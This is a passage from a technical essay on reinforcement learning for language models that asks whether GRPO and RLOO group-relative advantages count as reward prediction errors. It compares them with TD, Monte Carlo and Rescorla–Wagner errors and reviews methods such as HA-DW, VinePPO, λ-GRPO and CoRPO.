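The error is large only when groups are small and the prompt is very hard or very easy. If the prompt in the running example has a true success rate of 0.25, the error is less than 0.03. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to rewards between 0 and 1. They argue that when training skips groups whose rewards are too similar, the remaining groups may have a different average from the full set.

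They conclude that GRPO gives correct answers to hard prompts too little credit. At p = 0.05, a correct completion in a mixed group gets an average advantage of 0.83, whereas its true advantage is 0.95. But this gap comes almost entirely from including the completion itself in the group mean, which multiplies its advantage by 7/8. With the leave-one-out mean, the average is 0.95. Once one completion is correct, the group is almost certain to be mixed, so the other seven are effectively an ordinary sample. Selecting mixed groups mainly distorts the advantages of wrong completions. Their true advantage is −0.05, but in mixed groups GRPO gives them −0.145 on average and RLOO gives them −0.166.

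### Does the selection mislead the policy?

Even this distortion doesn't change the direction of the average update for a prompt. A group with equal rewards contributes zero, so the average update over all groups equals the average over mixed groups (those with unequal rewards) times the probability of a mixed group. At p = 0.05 that probability is 0.337, so discarding the groups with equal rewards makes the average update about three times as long, but it still points along the true gradient. This argument holds for the unscaled advantages of both GRPO and RLOO, since it requires only that the discarded contributions are zero.

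The lengthening factor does depend on the prompt. It is 2.97 at p = 0.05 but only 1.11 at p = 0.25, so discarding groups could change how much each prompt counts. Whether it does depends on how the algorithm fills its batch:

- Plain GRPO leaves the zero-signal groups in the batch and divides by the total number of completions. Nothing changes.
- DAPO, a variant of GRPO, draws new prompts until it has enough mixed groups. Hard prompts then enter the batch less often, which exactly offsets their longer updates. The whole update grows by one common factor.
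- An algorithm could instead keep sampling the same prompt until a mixed group appears. A prompt with p = 0.05 would then count 2.7 times as much, relative to one with p = 0.25, as it does in plain GRPO.

Only the last procedure changes the balance between prompts, at least before standard-deviation scaling, which has effects of its own.

The theorem describes what the group means will be for a fixed success rate, but in training we see the group mean and don't know the success rate. Yang and colleagues ran an experiment that starts from the group mean. They selected prompts on which the model Qwen3-4B-Base had got exactly one of eight completions right, then sampled 128 completions of each. Fewer than 16 correct completions suggests that the original mean of 1/8 was too high. This was the result for 24 of 50 prompts from the MATH dataset and 15 of 50 from DAPO-Math-17k. For the other 61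 prompts, the original mean was about right or too low.

By Bayes' rule, if all success rates between 0 and 1 were equally common, the prompts with one correct completion out of eight would have an average success rate of (1 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.2, which is above 1/8. A low group mean is partly bad luck, so the prompt is usually somewhat easier than the mean suggests. A low mean tends to overstate the value only if the training set contains many very hard prompts. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't justify lowering the mean whenever it is below one half.

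### A correction that remembers earlier batches

The remedy that Yang and colleagues propose does roughly that. They call it History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW). It keeps a number C, an estimate of the model's success rate across all prompts. After each batch, C becomes

(1 − σ) C + σ b

where b is the success rate in the latest batch and σ depends on how much C has fluctuated recently. This is the running average of reinforcement comparison with a variable learning rate. HA-DW doesn't subtract C from the reward, however. It uses C to decide whether a prompt is hard or easy for the current model.

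If the group mean m is below C, HA-DW multiplies the advantages of correct completions by e^|m − C| and those of wrong completions by e^−|m − C|. If m is above C, it swaps the two factors. It then multiplies all the advantages by the same constant.

Suppose C is 0.5. In the running example, |m − C| is 0.25, so before applying the constant, HA-DW changes the advantages of correct completions from +0.75 to +0.96 and those of wrong ones from −0.25 to −0.19. We would get the same advantages by subtracting a baseline of 0.17 instead of 0.25 and making the update 1.16 times as large. If all success rates were equally common, the best estimate after two correct answers out of eight would be 0.3, so HA-DW would be moving the baseline away from the prompt's likely value. It also enlarges the updates for unusual prompts, by a factor of 1.36 for a group with only one correct completion.

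Yang and colleagues improved accuracy by adding HA-DW to GRPO and two of its variants, which they tested on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose by 0.9 to 2.9 points in all nine combinations of model and algorithm. For Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, it rose from 46.5% to 48.7%, or to 48.0% when training with and without HA-DW stopped after generating 120 million tokens.

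Two of their other results cast doubt on whether better value estimates caused the improvement. Raising the group size from 8 to 16 brought average accuracy only to 47.0, although at p = 0.05 the larger group removes about 60% of the error in the mean of mixed groups. Replacing C with a fixed threshold of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 gave accuracies of 48.1, 47.8 and 48.0, respectively. According to the theorem, the error changes sign at 0.5, yet that threshold did no better than the other two. A simpler explanation is that giving more weight to correct answers on hard prompts helps, whether or not their original advantages were wrong.

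### When one batch serves several updates

DeepSeekMath made one update per batch, but many implementations make more. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) gives four as a typical number. The completions, their rewards and the group mean stay fixed during these updates while the policy changes. If the first three updates raise the success rate on the example prompt from 0.25 to 0.32, the fourth still subtracts 0.25, which is an estimate of the earlier policy's expected reward.

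An outdated baseline does not necessarily bias the gradient. GRPO multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If it used the exact ratio for the whole completion, the weighted average over old completions would equal an average over new ones, and a baseline fixed in advance would still add nothing to the expected gradient. But GRPO uses clipped ratios for single tokens. Also, after the first update the new parameters depend on the completions in the batch, so even the leave-one-out mean is no longer independent of the completion it is used to evaluate.

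The available proof does not cover this case. *Group Policy Gradient* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) extends group averages from language models to reinforcement learning in general. It proves that the estimated gradient approaches the true one as the group grows, but only for a single update per batch.

In practice, a few updates seem to do little damage. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time in their PPO experiments, which suggests that the policy changes slowly between updates. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a harsher test, which trained a model of about 1 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Each batch of 256 completions was spread over 32 updates, so the last update used data from a much older policy. With GRPO's usual clipping, final accuracy was 53.8% and 52.1% in two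 runs, compared with 52.6% for training on fresh data. Without any correction for the age of the data, it was 48.1% and 49.1%. With unclipped ratios, it was 48.0% and 46.3%.

The four methods in that test differed only in how they weighted old completions. The group mean was equally old in all four, so the losses must come from the weighting. An estimate of an older policy's value evidently worked well enough as a baseline.

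Reusing completions from much earlier steps is riskier. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) describes a method that stores individual completions and mixes them into later batches, giving priority to those with large advantages. According to the paper, the reused part of each update is a biased estimate of the current gradient, and the method limits this bias by discarding old entries. Suppose the method stores a correct completion from the running example with its advantage of +0.75, and the model later learns to solve the prompt 60% of the time. The true advantage of a correct completion is then only +0.40.

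## Can there be a reward prediction error without temporal-difference bootstrapping?

Even if the group mean accurately estimates V(x), one could still object that "reward prediction error" often means the TD error. The TD error compares predictions at successive moments, and GRPO and RLOO make no predictions about unfinished completions.

But the TD error is only one of three candidates:

| Error | Formula | When it is available | Includes a later prediction? |
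|---|---|---|---|
| Rescorla–Wagner | r − r̂ | Once per trial | No |
| Temporal-difference | r + γ V̂(next state) − V̂(present state) | After every step | Yes |
| Monte Carlo | Total reward from this state to the end − V̂(present state) | For every state, once the episode ends | No |

Neuroscientists call the Rescorla–Wagner error a reward prediction error, although it involves no bootstrapping. Training language models with PPO can also involve such an error. According to *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024), PPO trains its critic to reduce the squared difference between the predicted value and the reward that actually followed. That difference is a Monte Carlo error, and it is plainly a prediction error because it is used to correct a predictor.

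*Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (Rojas and Lee, 2026) traces two readings of "TD error" to a 1988 paper by Sutton. One is a bootstrapped target minus a prediction. The other is the difference between successive predictions, which Rojas and Lee formalize as the change an update makes to a prediction, divided by the learning rate. The two are equal if the learner keeps its values in a table, but they can differ in a neural network. Only the first reading extends easily to GRPO, because we can replace the bootstrapped target with the final reward, but GRPO has no stored prediction for an update to change.

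### The TD errors along a completion add up

The TD and Monte Carlo errors are closely related. Let V̂₀ be a critic's prediction at the prompt and V̂ₜ its prediction after token t. Suppose that there is no discounting, that the only reward is r at the last token, T, and that nothing more can be earned after that. The TD errors are then

δ₁ = V̂₁ − V̂₀

δ₂ = V̂₂ − V̂₁

and so on, up to

δ_T = r − V̂_{T−1}

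When we add up the errors, every intermediate prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these predictions cancel and leave r − V̂₀. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) derives the general version, with discounting and rewards at every step.

Suppose the critic predicts 0.25 at the prompt of a correct three-token completion, 0.40 after the first token and 0.70 after the second, and the grader then awards 1. The TD errors are 0.15, 0.30 and 0.30, which add up to 0.75. This is the unscaled advantage that GRPO gives a correct completion in the group of eight. If the two intermediate predictions were badly wrong, say 0.9 and −3, the errors would be 0.65, −3.9 and 4.0, which still add up to 0.75. The only prediction that affects the total is the one at the prompt, which the group mean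 replaces. Kazemnejad and colleagues make the same point about RLOO, describing its baseline as a Monte Carlo estimate of value "but solely for the initial state."

The group-relative advantage therefore estimates the sum of the TD errors that a critic would have produced along the completion. Any error in the group mean carries over in full to this estimate.

If the predictions are exact, the variances of the TD errors also add up to the variance of the final reward. This is because each error averages 0 given the text so far, so errors at different tokens are uncorrelated. On a prompt with a success rate of 0.25, the total variance is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19, and a few decisive tokens may account for most of it.

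### From one step to the whole completion

PPO's parameter λ, which sets how much it bootstraps, comes from generalized advantage estimation (GAE). Schulman and colleagues define the advantage of the token at position t as

Aₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only the token's own TD error remains. At λ = 1, with no discounting, the sum telescopes to the final reward minus the prediction just before the token. For the three-token completion, the advantages are:

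| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAE, λ = 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| GAE, λ = 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| GAE, λ = 0.95 | 0.706 | 0.585 | 0.30 |
| GAE, λ = 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| GRPO, unscaled | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

GRPO and GAE with λ = 1 assign the same advantage to the first token. Their advantages differ afterwards because the critic's prediction rises to 0.40 and then to 0.70, which leaves a smaller prediction error for later tokens.

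At λ = 1, even an inaccurate critic doesn't bias the gradient, because its prediction serves only as a baseline. The effect of a lower λ depends on the completion's length. In a 100-token completion with λ = 0.95, the last TD error has a weight of 0.95⁹⁹, or about 0.6%, in the first token's advantage. That advantage then depends almost entirely on the critic's predictions over the next few dozen tokens.

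Schulman and colleagues developed the method for simulated walking robots, where the best λ was much lower than the best discount factor, so some bootstrapping helped. For chat models, however, Ahmadian and colleagues got the highest reward in their 2024 sweep at λ = 1, without bootstrapping. Kazemnejad and colleagues also settled on λ = 1 for mathematics, after searching between 0.95 and 1 for PPO on RhoMath, a model with 1.1 billion parameters.

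At λ = 1, PPO's best setting, the advantage is also a Monte Carlo error. If GRPO doesn't compute a prediction error because it doesn't bootstrap, then neither does PPO at this setting, even though PPO has an explicit predictor.

The sweeps don't show that TD errors are useless for language models, because the critics may simply have been poor. Kazemnejad and colleagues checked PPO's critic on DeepSeekMath 7B by sampling 256 continuations from each reasoning step and treating the share that were correct as the true value. The share of the critic's predictions within 0.05 of this value started low and reached only 65%. For most of training, the critic identified the best of five possible next steps at close to chance level. Yet it looked well trained by the usual measure, explaining 70 to 90% of the variance in values. A critic could achieve that by recognizing which problems are hard, without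 being able to tell a good step from a bad one.

Work on critics has since revived. *TPPO* (2026) aims to improve credit assignment by training the value function better, and describes a related method, HL-Gauss PPO, that trains the critic by classification. Both appeared two years after the sweep by Ahmadian and colleagues, so that sweep doesn't show how much bootstrapping would suit these newer critics.

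### One action or many?

The sum of TD errors matters only if we treat each token as an action. Ahmadian and colleagues prefer to treat the whole completion as one action. They argue that the only "reward" before the last token is the KL penalty, which they don't consider meaningful. The environment also adds nothing unpredictable between tokens, since the next state is just the old text plus the new token. They conclude that the problem reduces to a bandit problem, in which the learner makes one choice and receives one reward.

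On this view, the episode ends after the single action. The terminal state has a value of 0, so the TD error is r − V(x), which equals both the Monte Carlo error and the Rescorla–Wagner error. GRPO and RLOO then estimate the TD error itself, and the objection about bootstrapping no longer applies because there is no later state whose value must be predicted.

Their evidence comes from comparing REINFORCE, which treated the completion as one action and subtracted a running average, with a policy gradient method that learned a separate baseline for each partial completion. GPT-4 judged the resulting answers against reference answers:

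| Task and model | One action: win rate | Token by token: win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization, Pythia-6.9B | 70.7% | 70.4% |
| Helpful and harmless chat, Pythia-6.9B | 37.9% | 36.4% |
| Helpful and harmless chat, Llama-7B | 55.3% | 52.3% |

Ignoring partial completions did no harm here. But the Llama models' chat replies averaged only 47 tokens with the first method and 39 with the second, whereas a mathematical solution may be thousands of tokens long. The comparison also depends on how well the method learned its baselines. Ahmadian and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not explore the leave-one-out baseline for partial sequences with intermediate rewards.

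Kazemnejad and colleagues start from the same fact about the environment and draw the opposite conclusion. Because a state is only text, we can return to any point in a completion and sample new endings from it, which is rarely possible in other reinforcement learning problems. The value of a partial completion is therefore well defined and measurable. They found that most reasoning steps hardly changed the chance of success, while a few changed it a lot. Treating the completion as one action hides this difference.

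Rewarding the completion as a single action gives the same gradient as giving every token the same advantage, because log probabilities add up across tokens. But whether we treat the completion or each token as an action affects which prediction errors we can define. This choice is also separate from whether to learn a value function. SPPO, a 2026 method described in *TPPO*, treats a whole chain of reasoning as one action but still learns a scalar value function.

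### The same number for every token

In the token-by-token view, GRPO assigns one error to the whole completion, not to each token separately. Williams described the same property in the episodic version of REINFORCE in 1992, writing that it works by "essentially spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times", and reported that it was especially slow. For tasks with rewards at every step, he sketched an improvement that credits each action only with the rewards that come after it. This doesn't help when a grader gives one score at the end, because the score comes after every token.

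A wrong completion can start with the same first token as the correct one above. That token raises the value from 0.25 to 0.40, a mistake at the second token lowers it to 0.10, and the reward is 0. The TD errors are +0.15, −0.30 and −0.10. GRPO gives all three tokens an advantage of −0.25, so it makes the good first token less likely.

Uniform credit is noisy in any single completion but correct on average over many. If the value after the first token is 0.40, then 40% of completions that start with it are correct and get +0.75, while 60% are wrong and get −0.25. The average is 0.30 − 0.15 = +0.15, which is the first token's TD error. For a later token, the average is the sum of the TD errors up to and including that token. The earlier errors were fixed before the policy chose the token, so they act as a baseline and don't change the average gradient.

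### Hidden step rewards in groups with shared openings

Some of this averaging happens within a single group. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) proves that GRPO is equivalent to an algorithm that uses a process reward model, a grader that scores the individual steps of a solution instead of only the outcome.

Suppose that four of the eight completions in the running example begin with the same sentence, and that two of these four are correct. Each token of that sentence receives +0.75 twice and −0.25 twice, for a total of +1. The average is +0.25, which equals the mean reward of those four completions (0.5) minus the group mean (0.25). GRPO therefore treats the opening sentence exactly as if a grader had given it a reward of 0.5. Since 0.5 is a Monte Carlo estimate of the value after that sentence, GRPO's update contains an estimate of the sum of the TD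 errors over the sentence, +0.25, even though the algorithm never calculates this number explicitly.

The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss that averages over all tokens in the group, as DAPO's does. The original GRPO loss first averages within each completion, so the shared tokens would have different weights in completions of different lengths.

To see how often openings overlap, Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Only 12 of 6,700 groups had no shared openings with a group size of 6, and none of 1,100 did with a group size of 36. However, a single shared first token is enough for a group to count as having a shared opening. The share of each completion that overlapped with another is more relevant, and it increased sharply during training. Once a completion has diverged from all the others, its remaining tokens still all receive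 the same value.

Sullivan and Koller regard one consequence as a flaw. If three completions share an opening, that opening's contribution to the update counts three times. When the opening's mean reward is below the group mean, GRPO therefore strongly discourages it, even if the best completion in the group begins that way. Their remedy, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of completions that share it. (Their λ labels a set of completions and has nothing to do with GAE.) In four comparisons with GRPO, average accuracy on five benchmarks changed as follows:

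| Model | KL penalty | GRPO | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | No | 48.4% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Yes | 53.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | No | 8.4% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Yes | 10.0% | 9.7% |

The repeated counting is probably not an error. An unbiased gradient estimate has to count common openings more often than rare ones, because the average reward depends on how often the policy produces each. λ-GRPO gives up unbiasedness to explore rare openings more, which may be why it helps.

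### Measuring values inside a completion

VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al.) estimates intermediate values directly. It splits a solution into reasoning steps, samples K new continuations (nine by default) from the end of each step, and averages their rewards. A step's advantage is the estimated value after it minus the estimated value before it, plus any reward received. Every token in the step gets this advantage. VinePPO does not train the policy on the extra continuations.

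The formula has the form of a TD error and uses a later value in place of the final reward. But this value is an average of complete sampled outcomes, so the method gives an error for each step without any learned predictor. Sampling also keeps the gradient estimate unbiased even with K = 1, whereas a TD error from an inaccurate learned critic is biased.

In one of their examples, the problem is to find the vertex of a parabola. The solution has eight steps. The two where the model completes the square have advantages of 0.2 and 0.5, and the other six have 0. Since the advantages sum to 0.7 and the answer is correct, the value at the prompt must have been about 0.3. An algorithm with uniform credit would have given each step about 0.7. In another example, the model confuses the input of a function with its output, and that step alone gets −0.6.

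But the estimates are noisy. With nine continuations and a true value of 0.5, the standard error is 0.17 for each estimate and 0.24 for the difference between two. In a third example, Kazemnejad and colleagues see nothing especially wrong or insightful in two routine steps in adding fractions, yet the steps get −0.3 and +0.4, which noise alone could produce.

VinePPO achieved higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. Every method trained on the same number of completions, but VinePPO also generated the extra continuations. On MATH, this increased the time per training step from 80 to 380 seconds for the smaller model and from 312 to 583 seconds for the larger one. It still reached PPO's best accuracy sooner, in a third of the time for the smaller model and two thirds for the larger,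 because it needed far fewer steps.

The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) cautions that feeding a partial completion back into the model as text may not restore exactly the internal state the model had when it first wrote that text. The estimate is then unbiased for the restarted model, which may differ slightly from the original.

### Giving tokens different weights without estimating values

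Other methods vary the credit within a completion with less computation. One group uses eligibility traces, an old technique from TD learning. A trace is a running sum of past tokens' gradients that gives older gradients less weight. When a TD error occurs, the algorithm multiplies it by the trace, which adjusts the probabilities of many earlier tokens at once. *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (Mou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that PPO's gradient, without clipping, exactly equals the sum of each TD error times the trace at that moment. This is GAE's calculation in a different order, since a trace applies each error to earlier tokens instead of collecting the later errors for each token.

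GRPO has no TD errors to propagate back, so trace methods substitute the completion's group-relative advantage at every token. This replaces different errors with repeated copies of their sum. With a decay of 0.9, the tokens of the three-token completion get 2.71, 1.9 and 1 times the advantage of 0.75, regardless of their content. In a long completion, every token except the last 21 gets between 9 and 10 times the advantage. The trace mainly reduces the weight on the last tokens and doesn't distinguish good steps from mistakes.

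This approach has had mixed results. In four comparisons in *GRPO-λ* (2025), one version of the traces raised average accuracy three times and left it almost unchanged once (20.8% against 20.9%). Another version raised it twice and lowered it twice.

Mou and colleagues give the extra credit only to the 20% of tokens at which the model was most uncertain about what to write next. On five mathematics benchmarks, this raised the average chance that at least one of 16 answers is correct by 1.8 points over GRPO for Qwen3-1.7B and by 6.2 points for Qwen3-4B, which reached 64.7%. Qwen3-4B reached 61.1% when the tokens were chosen at random, so more than half of its gain depended on which tokens received the credit. With Qwen3-8B, the average over three harder benchmarks rose from 46.6% to 49.2%, but accuracy on one of them, AIME 2024, fell from 69.6% to 58.6%.

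*FIPO* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, weights each token by how much the probabilities of the tokens after it have changed since the model generated the completion. Nearby tokens count for more than distant ones. With Qwen2.5-32B, this raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% under DAPO to a peak of 58%, and the average solution grew from about 4,000 tokens to more than 10,000. These weights depend on how the policy is changing, while Mou and colleagues select tokens by how uncertain the policy was. Neither method estimates the expected reward of an unfinished completion, so both redistribute the completion's single prediction error without adding new ones.

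## Is it a prediction if nothing is stored and the mean is computed afterwards?

An examiner who marks eight scripts and then averages the marks hasn't predicted any of them. GRPO computes its mean of 0.25 in the same way, and it keeps no estimate to use if the same prompt comes up again. According to this objection, the resulting advantage compares a completion with the others in its group. A reward prediction error would need an expectation that existed before the reward and that the reward could differ from.

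Shrinking the group to one completion makes the objection precise. With G = 1, the group mean is the completion's own reward, so the advantage is 0 whatever the grader decides. The leave-one-out mean is undefined, because there are no other completions. A learner that had stored an expectation of 0.25 would still register an error:

| Outcome | Reward minus group mean | Reward minus a stored expectation of 0.25 |
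|---|---|---|
| One completion, correct | 0 | +0.75 |
| One completion, wrong | 0 | −0.25 |
| Eight completions, two correct | +0.75 and −0.25 | +0.75 and −0.25 |
| Eight completions, all correct | 0 | +0.75 each |
| Eight completions, all wrong | 0 | −0.25 each |

Engineers who train on one completion per prompt therefore have to store something. *Li²SAO* (2026) learns a critic. *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) has only one usable sample per problem in one part of its training, so it keeps a running value for each prompt and subtracts that value as it stood before the latest reward.

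### Does the order of events matter?

RLOO's leave-one-out mean has the same statistical properties whether we compute it before or after the completion it is compared with, because it estimates V(x) without using that completion's reward. Suppose the model writes seven completions on Monday, one of them correct, and we record their mean reward of 1/7. On Tuesday, with unchanged parameters, it writes a correct eighth completion for the same prompt. Its reward exceeds Monday's mean by 6/7, and RLOO computes exactly this advantage when all eight completions arrive together.

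No single order puts every baseline before the reward it is compared with, because each completion's reward is also used in the baselines for the other seven. But Williams's theorem requires only that a baseline be independent of the completion it is used for, and another completion's reward can meet that condition even if it comes later.

On this account, the G = 1 test shows only that nobody can estimate an average without data. A Rescorla–Wagner learner meeting a new cue has no data either, so its first error depends on a default weight, usually 0. From the second trial onwards, however, its stored weight contains evidence, while a group of one still has none.

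The disagreement is partly about the word "prediction", which has at least three senses here. In the functional sense, a number is a prediction if it fills the role of the expected reward in the learning rule. In the statistical sense, it must estimate the expected reward from data that exclude the outcome being predicted. Statisticians use the word this way in cross-validation, where they "predict" a held-out observation they have already collected. In the psychological sense, the learner must hold the expectation before the outcome and then use the error to revise it.

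| Number subtracted | Functional | Statistical | Psychological |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant of 100 | Yes | No | No |
| GRPO's group mean | Yes | Nearly | No |
| RLOO's leave-one-out mean | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rescorla and Wagner's predicted reward | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The functional sense is too weak to settle the question, since even the constant 100 counts as a prediction under it. Calling the group-relative advantage a reward prediction error requires the statistical sense, which RLOO satisfies. The objection works only if the psychological sense is part of the definition.

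The objector can point to a real difference between the two rules. Rescorla and Wagner's rule corrects a forecast, so an error of −0.25 lowers the expectation. GRPO improves the behaviour being forecast. An advantage of −0.25 makes a wrong completion less likely, which on average raises the prompt's expected reward and therefore the next group mean.

### How the error fades

The two errors also disappear for different reasons. If the model always succeeds on a prompt and earns a reward of 1, a Rescorla–Wagner learner that starts at 0 has an error of 1 on the first trial, and the error shrinks as the weight approaches 1. GRPO's advantages are 0 from the first group because every completion earns the same reward, even if that reward is higher than there was reason to expect.

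If the policy stays fixed at a success rate of 0.25 while it generates one group after another, the Rescorla–Wagner error averages 0.25 at first and falls towards 0 as the prediction improves, although individual trials still produce errors. Group-relative advantages are computed without using results from earlier groups. They average 0 from the start, and their typical size does not shrink as the model produces more groups.

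The signal fades only if the policy changes. With rewards of 0 and 1, the average squared advantage before scaling is p(1 − p)(G − 1)/G. For a group of eight, it rises from 0.16 at p = 0.25 to 0.22 at p = 0.5, then falls to 0.08 at p = 0.9 and 0.01 at p = 0.99. The chance that a group contains both rewards also peaks at p = 0.5, as *ThinkPrior* (2026) proves. So as a model masters a hard prompt, the advantages on it first grow and then vanish, whereas the error of a predictor approaching a fixed reward only shrinks.

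The signal also vanishes when the success rate p is near 0. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that for small p the chance of a mixed group is about G times p. At p = 0.001 and G = 8, fewer than 1 group in 100 gives any learning signal. A predictor that had learned to expect no reward would also have an error of 0 in an all-wrong group, but such a group is poor evidence that the model can't solve the prompt. Eight failures in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a success rate as high as 31%.

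Subtracting a fixed number could restore an error in such groups. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a report on training a model for operations research, tested a baseline of 0.1 in groups where no completion earned a positive reward, which gave every failure a negative advantage. After comparing this and other changes over 200 updates, its developers kept the plain group mean.

### An error that stops once the reward is predicted

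Turner and Einhorn (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, argue that ordinary advantages cause problems because they don't fade as a prediction error should. They criticize the expected TD error, which subtracts the predicted value of the present state. In their example, a model completes "We had a" with "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. Each update adds the advantage to the logit of the chosen word (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities), and the value estimate jumps to the latest reward. After "party" has pulled the estimate down to 0.5, "wedding" is better than expected again, although its reward hasn't changed. The same reward can therefore drive unlimited updates, until the model almost always chooses "wedding", which is called mode collapse.

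Their alternative, the action-conditioned TD error, subtracts the reward predicted for the action actually taken:

A*(s, a) = E[r + γ V̂(next state)] − Q̂(s, a)

where s is the state, a is the action and Q̂ is the prediction for that action.

| Episode | Word | Ordinary advantage | Chance of "wedding" afterwards | Action-conditioned error | Chance of "wedding" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
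| 1 | wedding | 1 | 73% | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | party | −0.5 | 82% | 0.5 | 62% |
| 3 | party | 0 | 82% | 0 | 62% |
| 4 | wedding | 0.5 | 88% | 0 | 62% |

Once the learner's reward estimate for each word is correct, the action-conditioned error is 0 and learning stops. The model still outputs "party" 38% of the time, so it never becomes optimal, as Turner and Einhorn intend.

Turner and Einhorn tested the idea on a three-layer transformer with a vocabulary of two tokens, "cooperate" and "defect". It played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting after cooperating earned 2, cooperating twice earned 0.5, defecting twice earned −0.74, and cooperating after defecting earned −1.76. The best strategy was to alternate. With PPO, the model immediately learned this strategy and stopped doing anything else. With the action-conditioned error, it first alternated with high probability,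 then drifted slowly back towards a mixture over 10,000 epochs. Results varied between runs, and Turner and Einhorn suspected that the policy might be heading for a uniform mixture, which would no longer favour the better strategy.

Commenters on the post objected that the advantage doesn't oscillate. They blamed the oscillation on estimating value by a moving average with a constant learning rate (1 in the example), and mode collapse on too little exploration. Turner replied that the action-conditioned error converges even with a constant learning rate. Another commenter asked about a choice between saving a life and committing murder, where we would want the policy to collapse completely onto one option.

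The commenters are right about the oscillation. With an exact value in place of the moving average, the gap between the two logits still grows by p(1 − p) per episode on average, where p is now the chance of "wedding". The growth slows but never stops. GRPO has no stored value to oscillate, and its logits can grow without limit in the same way. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-level Mode Collapse In Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) shows that the collapse follows from maximizing expected reward, so exploration isn't the whole explanation either.

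Turner designed the new error to "mimic reward prediction error", reasoning that a network isn't surprised by its own action. The size of the error depends on what the prediction is conditioned on. If the grader is deterministic, a finished completion fixes its reward, so a perfect Q̂ leaves an error of 0 for all eight completions in the running example. The +0.75 measures how good a completion the policy happened to draw, given only the prompt, and not surprise at the grade of a finished text. If a reward prediction error has to measure surprise at that grade, PPO's advantages and those of a perfect critic don't qualify either. This requirement also has a serious drawback, because the action-conditioned error trains the policy to reflect predicted rewards instead of maximizing them. Turner agreed in the comments that, in the tabular case with a uniform starting policy, this amounts to learning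 to predict the rewards and then sampling from a transformed version of the predictions.

### Comparison instead of prediction

On the rival reading, the advantages compare completions with each other, not with an expected reward. *MemPO* (2026) describes group-based methods as modelling "relative preferences among a set of candidate answers". This reading is clearest for groups of two with standard-deviation scaling, where *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out that the advantages depend only on which completion scored higher, not on the margin.

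Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, derive the unscaled update entirely from comparisons. They look for a policy that gets more reward without moving far from the current one, where a parameter τ sets how strongly movement is penalized. The best such policy multiplies the current probability of each completion by e^(r/τ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The rescaling cancels when we compare two completions, so their log odds must shift by (r₁ − r₂)/τ. They penalize the squared violation of this condition for every pair in the group. One gradient step on this penalty gives the unscaled update, which weights each completion by its reward minus the group mean.

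Subtracting the mean is only a way of adding up reward comparisons between completions, which doesn't require an estimate of V(x). Each correct completion in the group of eight beats six others by 1 and ties with one, for a total of 6, which is 8 times its difference from the mean reward, 0.75. Each wrong one loses to two others by 1 and ties with the rest, for a total of −2, which is 8 × −0.25.

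The comparative and predictive readings give the same update for every sample when the current policy wrote all the completions, as Zhou and colleagues' pairwise formula suggested. The updates differ when another policy wrote some of them. Suppose a stronger model writes four of eight completions and gets them all right, while the current policy gets one of its own four right. The group mean is then 0.625, although the policy's own completions suggest a value of 0.25. On the comparative reading, the policy's correct completion should get an advantage of +0.375, its reward of 1 minus the group mean. On the predictive reading, it should get +0.75, its reward minus the policy's own mean. Yao and colleagues make no assumption about where the completions came from, so their derivation permits +0.375. They also warn that the plain algorithm can settle on a suboptimal policy when the data are badly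 distributed.

### The best of several wrong answers

When rewards distinguish between degrees of failure, comparing each completion with the group mean can give a failure a positive advantage. *CoRPO* trained Qwen3-8B to judge which of two candidate solutions is correct. The reward was 1 or 0.5 for a right verdict, depending on the model's confidence, and −1 or −2 for a wrong one. In one group the mean was −1.125, which is what seven rewards of −1 and one of −2 would give. A wrong verdict with a reward of −1 then had an advantage of +0.125, so GRPO made it more likely. In a representative batch from early in training, 18% of completions were failures with a positive advantage.

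The proposed remedy is to subtract the group mean or a fixed threshold, whichever is higher. With a threshold of 0, the verdict above gets −1. Average accuracy over 16 samples changed as follows:

| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% |

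CoRPO lost about 1.5 points on the subject it trained on. On the other subject, it gained about 1.5 points in one case and almost nothing in the second. This is modest support for the claim that CoRPO generalizes better.

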